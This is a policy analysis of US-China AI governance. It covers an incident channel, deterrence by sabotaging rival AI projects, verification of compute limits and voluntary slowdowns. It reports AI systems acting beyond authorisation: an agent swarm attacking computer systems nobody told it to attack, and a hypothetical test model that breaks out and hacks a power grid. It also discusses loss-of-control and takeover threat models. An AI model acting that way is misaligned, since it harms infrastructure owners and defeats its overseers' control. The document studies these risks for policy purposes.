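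Putting the Treasury in charge has some advantages. Bessent is close to Trump, has a long-standing interest in AI and already knows his Chinese counterparts. But Asia Society points out that his staff is small and the Treasury has rarely played a major part in AI policy. Similarly, He Lifeng oversees finance and trade with the United States, but other senior leaders oversee science policy and the internet regulator. The PLA has its own units that follow commercial AI. Asia Society concludes that the Chinese officials who negotiate can't direct the military and security agencies whose conduct matters most.

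Linking AI talks to trade also carries a risk. The tariff truce between the two countries runs out on 10 January 2027, and a dispute over soya beans could interrupt talks about AI systems escaping human control. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* instead recommends regular exchanges about risk that don't depend on concessions, and a separate forum for export controls.

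The dialogue's agenda may eventually require military and intelligence agencies to take part. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That testing is done by the American civilian testing centre, not Bessent's Treasury. But under Trump's June order the government's main test of hacking ability is classified, and the NSA is very unlikely to explain it to a country whose hackers it is trying to stop.

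Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would be an easier subject, because neither government wants a model to help third parties build them. China's national cybersecurity standards committee included this kind of misuse in its 2025 AI safety framework. The American experts on nuclear weapons work for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which has already turned secret knowledge into a list it could share with a company. Writing a version for China would be harder, but China already knows how to build a warhead and would learn little about that from the list.

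Finding people for the Chinese side would also take some work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's AI safety association, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025.

### Who answers the call

Suppose a Chinese company is testing how well its new model can hack. Because of a configuration mistake like the one Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the test is connected to the internet. On a Saturday night the model breaks into the control system of a power company in Texas, and the developers don't notice for several hours.

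American analysts see an intrusion from China into the electricity grid. They have reason to suspect an attack, because in 2024 American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in such systems in order to disrupt them in a war. Tsinghua CISS has published a warning that either side could mistake an incident involving AI and hacking for deliberate escalation. The Chinese government therefore wants to say quickly that this intrusion is an accident and to explain how to stop it.

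If the Treasury answers, the duty officer may know a lot about sanctions but can't tell whether the Chinese explanation fits the intrusion. The officer then has to find someone at the NSA late on a Saturday who can. But the treasury secretary can probably reach the president.

The NSA could compare the explanation with its own data within minutes. But its director also commands US Cyber Command, which would carry out any retaliation against Chinese networks. A Chinese official would be describing a Chinese model and its weaknesses to the organisation best able to exploit them, so might say too little to be convincing.

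The civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, could warn the power company and help it remove the intruder, but CISA has no authority to stop a military response.

How far the Americans can trust a call also depends on who makes it. A Chinese commerce ministry official might sincerely report an accident and be wrong, because the ministry may not know what the PLA or the Ministry of State Security is doing with the same model. The Ministry of State Security would know more about its own operations, but the Americans would have the least reason to believe it.

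A workable channel would need an office that can reach the national leader at any hour, with technical staff on call from both civilian and security agencies. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a fuller arrangement. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. They would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set rules for notifying each other and review incidents afterwards. Incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a drone straying over a border, would go through existing defence channels. But nobody may know at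 first which kind of incident has occurred, as in the Texas case, where the call has to settle that question.

The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow is a partial model for an AI channel between the United States and China. It was a teleprinter link with its American end in the Pentagon, and operators tested it every hour. Military staff received and translated the messages, but the president decided how to reply. An AI channel could likewise use the security agencies' staff without letting them control the conversation.

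Before the United States could warn China about a model, the company that built it would have to tell the American government. Neither version of the September agreement mentions companies.

### What the talks are worth

Sceptics can point to the missing definitions, the lack of verification and the timing. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said competition wouldn't affect the understanding on military AI. He also said American companies had to stay ahead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

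The objection about chip controls is the weakest of these. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits while both were building missiles, and American chip controls were already in force when Biden and Xi met in Lima. The controls do make it harder for Chinese officials, who were already doubtful, to believe that American concern about safety is sincere.

The lack of verification matters more for some promises than for others. A warning about an incident is useful even without verification, because the country that receives it can compare it with what it sees on its own networks. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is harder to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from a satellite as one that doesn't. Each side would have to trust the other or find a new way of checking.

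The American position also limits what the talks can lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology. China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and plans to host a new world AI organisation in Shanghai. Bilateral talks avoid this disagreement, and Kratsios's words don't rule out an incident channel or even a treaty between the two countries. But they suggest the administration would resist any outside body that checked whether the two countries were keeping their promises.

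Defenders of the talks expect less from them. Analysts told CBS News that the September summit had produced no breakthrough but was useful because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both. Their model is a 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea.

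That precedent also shows how fragile such contact can be, and a channel isn't much use in a crisis if either side closes it to show anger. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled the maritime meetings and two other sets of military talks, and suspended talks on climate change. Most of these contacts took more than a year to resume. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence chiefs.

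The events of November 2026 were a little more encouraging. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy, and China had called the accusations groundless. In 1999 a spy scandal ended the contacts between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. This time Trump and Xi met anyway. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described their "close rapport", and Bessent said the affair didn't come up. But a channel between the two countries has to outlast both presidents, so their friendship is a poor basis for it, as the end of the Geneva talks showed.

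Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known agenda covers tariff cuts and the trade truce, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The two leaders could still improve the incident channel there with little effort, by naming the office at each end and setting a date for the first test call.

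## Proposals to restrain the race: deterrence, verified limits and slower development

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on might stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't oblige either country to build AI more slowly. Four proposals deal with the race itself. The United States could try to win it outright, rival governments could threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, they could instead agree on limits and check them, or American companies could slow down without waiting for China. All four need intelligence agencies to find out what the other side is doing, so the agencies' role in AI safety would mostly be verification. Trying to win and threatening sabotage would also give the agencies work that has little to do with civilian AI safety.

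### Losing to a rival or losing control

Which of these proposals people favor depends largely on which danger they fear most. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country racing to build superintelligence may lose to its rival, provoke a war or lose control of what it builds. Arms races have always carried the first two risks, but the third is new and would threaten everyone's survival, whoever built the system. Racing makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time and money for alignment research and makes it harder for American and Chinese scientists to collaborate on it.

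Nobody knows how likely a loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would be foolish to ignore a danger this large even if it probably isn't real. But a hawkish official could say much the same about a permanent Chinese dictatorship over the world, so the two dangers have to be compared.

The payoffs in Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model offer a rough way to do it: 1 for a state's own safe victory, 1 − n for its rival's, where n is enmity, and 0 for a disaster. Suppose two equal states race, each wins half the time, and the chance of disaster is d. Each can then expect

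(1 − d)(1 − n/2)

If one state drops out and its rival continues with complete safety, the state that dropped out gets 1 − n. At n = 0.5, racing is the better choice only if the chance of disaster is below a third. At n = 0.9, it is better up to a chance of about 82 percent. Two officials who agree on the chance of disaster could therefore disagree about racing if only one of them thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster. The calculation may also overstate the payoff from dropping out, since a rival without competitors might still be careless.

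Enmity seems to have affected decisions like this before. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and Germany had surrendered by the time of the test. They worry that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 percent.

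Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls that story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd for a country in an all-out race. However, their evidence about China comes mostly from its government's public statements and actions, which wouldn't reveal a secret project.

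### An American project to win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for winning the AI race in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected the American government to take charge of the leading AI companies' work within a few years, in something like a new Manhattan Project. He thought superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that the companies' security was far too weak to keep their secrets from China.

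He also argued that a country comfortably ahead could "cash in" part of its lead for safety, for example by spending some months on alignment at the most dangerous stage. Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

The security agencies would have to guard the models against spies, vet the researchers and probably help to run the project. Civilian testers might need security clearances just to see the models, and publishing their findings would be even harder.

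Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives the safety argument some support, because a clear lead often makes the leader more careful and disaster less likely. But in the model, states already have their capabilities when the race begins. A country that starts a crash programme to gain a lead is already racing, and if its rival does the same, the two may end up level again and more hostile.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a response. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, who is now at Meta, ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They picture the project as a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily find and missiles could hit. Many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens. They think China would act before the project succeeded, because China would be in danger whether or not the Americans controlled the result.

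Rendall and colleagues find further gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. After reaching superintelligence without a war, the United States would have to disarm China or intimidate it into accepting American safety rules. They add that an American president would have to want those rules, and they think Trump has shown little concern for alignment. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could keep a dictatorship in power forever, but an American monopoly on it could also help a would-be dictator in Washington.

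His warning about theft is more convincing than the rest of his argument. A country that slows down for safety gains little if its rival can steal its model and keep developing it, so every other proposal to restrain the race also needs good security.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. They argue that a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has strong reason to stop the project before it finishes, and that the rival, knowing this, won't try to build it.

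The paper describes a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

- Spies read the developers' messages and learn what the project is doing.
- Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training, for instance by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. The model is for the attackers, what Iran's centrifuges were for Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged them.
- Hackers openly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
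- Missiles hit data centres or the power plants that feed them.
- The state attacks many data centres or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles are probably unnecessary, because hacking should be enough. They also claim that this system already exists between AI powers, so governments need to maintain it rather than build it. Most of their suggestions for doing so come from the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable. AI powers could likewise agree not to bury their data centres, which would in any case take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They could also keep data centres away from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which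 responses.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would require more of intelligence agencies than nuclear deterrence does. Under nuclear deterrence, a government needs to detect an attack and be able to strike back afterwards. Under MAIM, it has to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, so its spies must know what the project is for, how close it is to success and whether the sabotage worked.

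That is a lot to expect of intelligence agencies. The same data centre can be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions, and an agency that confuses the two may attack a harmless business. Agencies have misjudged simpler targets, including the Soviet missile force and the school in Minab. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list the surveillance of rival projects among the problems that have no neat technical solution.

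Secret sabotage is also hard to interpret. The paper notes that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which helps attackers hide. But the same unpredictability means that a developer may blame a foreign government for an ordinary failure, and that an attacker can't be sure of having done any damage. This uncertainty on both sides makes secret sabotage a weak deterrent.

Those who accept that sabotage might work worry mainly about escalation. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. They think war becomes more plausible if one side's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they compare the risk with the one President Kennedy took over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also cite critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubt that mutual sabotage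 would work.

Red lines are hard to draw because AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about the stage at which AI systems design their own successors without human help. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (autumn 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing part in building the next generation. If MAIM were the default, rivals should by now be threatening or sabotaging American projects, but no case of either is publicly known. Any sabotage may be secret, China may not see a danger yet, or it may see one but be unwilling to take the risk. Governments need to know which of these is true if they are to rely on deterrence.

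The proposal may be most useful for the inspections it could lead to. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to let outsiders confirm that a data centre is only serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect the site and report only whether the operator was following the rules.

### What a limit on computing power would check

Most plans for an agreement would limit computing power. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published Plan A, one of the more detailed versions, in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would stop frontier development in 2035 at the level of the best human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, let inspectors count its chips and audit its data centres, and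 train models only at audited sites.

National technical means could check some of this from outside, but not the most important parts:

| What a country declares | What can be seen from outside | What needs inspectors or devices on site |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Construction, cooling equipment, power lines | Whether the building contains AI chips |
| Electricity use | Rough estimates from substations and waste heat | Exact consumption |
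| Chips | Chip factories, but few of the chips themselves | Counts, serial numbers, destruction of old chips |
| Training runs | Very little | Records of what the chips did, and reruns of random parts of the training |

Electricity use is the most informative signal to monitor from a distance. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, draws roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling. Running at about 40 percent of their top speed, those chips could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about three days. An analyst who can estimate a site's power use can therefore estimate the most training it could have done. But newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so the analyst also needs to know which chips the site uses.

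Inspectors can learn much less from the power supply about how the site uses its chips. A large training run can make electricity use rise and fall in a recognisable pattern, but an operator could smooth this out. Fujimoto and Benz describe a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked alike from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement that experts everywhere would accept.

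Hendrycks and colleagues want chips to report their location, mainly to stop smuggling. The same feature could spare inspectors some work by helping to confirm that declared chips had not been moved. It would be little use against a government that made its own chips without it.

Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites. They could trace missing chips, follow engineers or intercept messages, as they did when looking for secret nuclear work. Their involvement would also make inspections harder to accept. An accurate list of data centres shows that a country is keeping an agreement, but it also identifies targets for the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

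### How growing computing power wears out an agreement

A pause may become harder to maintain even if both countries comply with it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, with the learning at first accounting for 81 percent of its progress. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because it has less and less left to learn from the leader.

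If the leader and the follower both pause, the gap between them stays the same, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the capacity to do research doubles every year. The later the follower starts cheating, therefore, the less time it needs to catch up. It would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it started two years later. The leader has the same amount of time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

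Gan then asks whether each country would want to keep the agreement. The outcomes have these values for each:

- 3.2 for cheating successfully;
- 2.5 if both keep the agreement, before the cost of monitoring;
- 1.0 if both race;
- 0.6 for waiting while the other cheats.

A side that cheats and is caught in time ends up in a race and receives 1.0. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p). Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, so monitoring removes the incentive to cheat if it catches more than about 32 percent of cheating in time.

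Monitoring produces findings at a rate of m a month, and the chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32 percent, mw has to be about 0.383. Eighteen months into the pause, when the follower needs 7.10 months to catch up, m must be 0.383 ÷ 7.10, or 0.0539. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27m, which comes to 1.46. That leaves 2.5 − 1.46 = 1.04, just better than the 1.0 from racing. Six months later it is no longer worth it:

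| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Cost to each country | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, far short of the five years in Plan A. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering the cheating, the agreement stays worthwhile for only 10.9 months. If the countries also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and can verify it, the period rises to 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement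 would hold at the baseline cost of monitoring.

These dates are much less certain than the direction. Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost for illustration and took several other figures from the AI Futures Project's scenario. He also assumes that briefly overtaking a paused leader is a decisive victory, although in his simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final goal first.

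The result changes considerably in one of his checks, which assumes the countries believe the scenario's own estimate that a race between them would end in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so monitoring can't deter it from cheating. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less deadly, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. Threats to restart a race may therefore be harder to make believable when the race is more dangerous.

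The model also assumes better intelligence than any real agency has, since findings are always true and a false alarm never restarts a race. Its monitoring only has to remove the temptation to cheat, which is a low standard because a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time. A government that wanted to hold that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would need six times as much monitoring. This would cost about 5.2 in the model's units, more than three times what cooperation is worth to that government. A cautious defence ministry might therefore reject an agreement that the countries in Gan's model would accept.

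The time needed to catch up shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. A fairly simple way to keep that time constant would be an agreement that also froze the number of chips. Inspectors would then have to watch chip factories as well as data centres. The factories are few, large and hard to hide, so satellites could monitor them more easily than training runs. But the companies that own them would lose a great deal of money.

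### Slowing down without a treaty

The 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that July asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. They made this request because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Dario Amodei took up their phrase that September. Besides faster progress, he was worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei proposed three steps:

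- AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

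He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also backed three bills on chips and argued that America's advantage over China was large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

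The essay also announced a delay at Anthropic itself, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November. The company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the two main reasons were to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

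A commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its chips for something else anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell, although the evaluators inside the company might.

Even a sincere delay of this kind may achieve very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, at most 7 percent of the six weeks, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so its staff can keep finding better methods while the big training run waits.

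Lifland expects more from waiting periods. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay such AI by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026) reached a similar result for superintelligence using the same group's model. The delays are limited because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A delay of 126 days is about a third of the shorter of the two periods Amodei hoped for.

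Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

In Gan's model, a waiting period that makes researchers use an older AI model cuts the leader's own risk of catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent. But if the follower keeps racing, the risk to the world rises from 80 to 87 percent, because the rule slows the leader most at the end, when AI models are most dangerous, and lets a less careful rival catch up. Fixing the shares of computing that go to research and safety works much better. With 5 percent for capabilities research and 25 percent for safety, the risk to the world is 41 percent. Lifland also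 prefers limits on computing for AI research, so even people who want to slow down may have better options than a waiting period.

Slowing down without a treaty seems to require the least from the security agencies, since they have no foreign promises to check. They could still help companies protect their models, which was one purpose of Anthropic's delay, and someone has to estimate how far behind China is. Amodei put Chinese models rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, while some estimates that reached Reuters put them only 90 days behind. A 126-day delay would leave part of a 6-to-12-month lead but would erase a 90-day lead unless Chinese companies also slowed down because they had less to copy. Civilian testers can measure the Chinese models that anyone can download, but the government depends largely on its spies to assess those that haven't been released.
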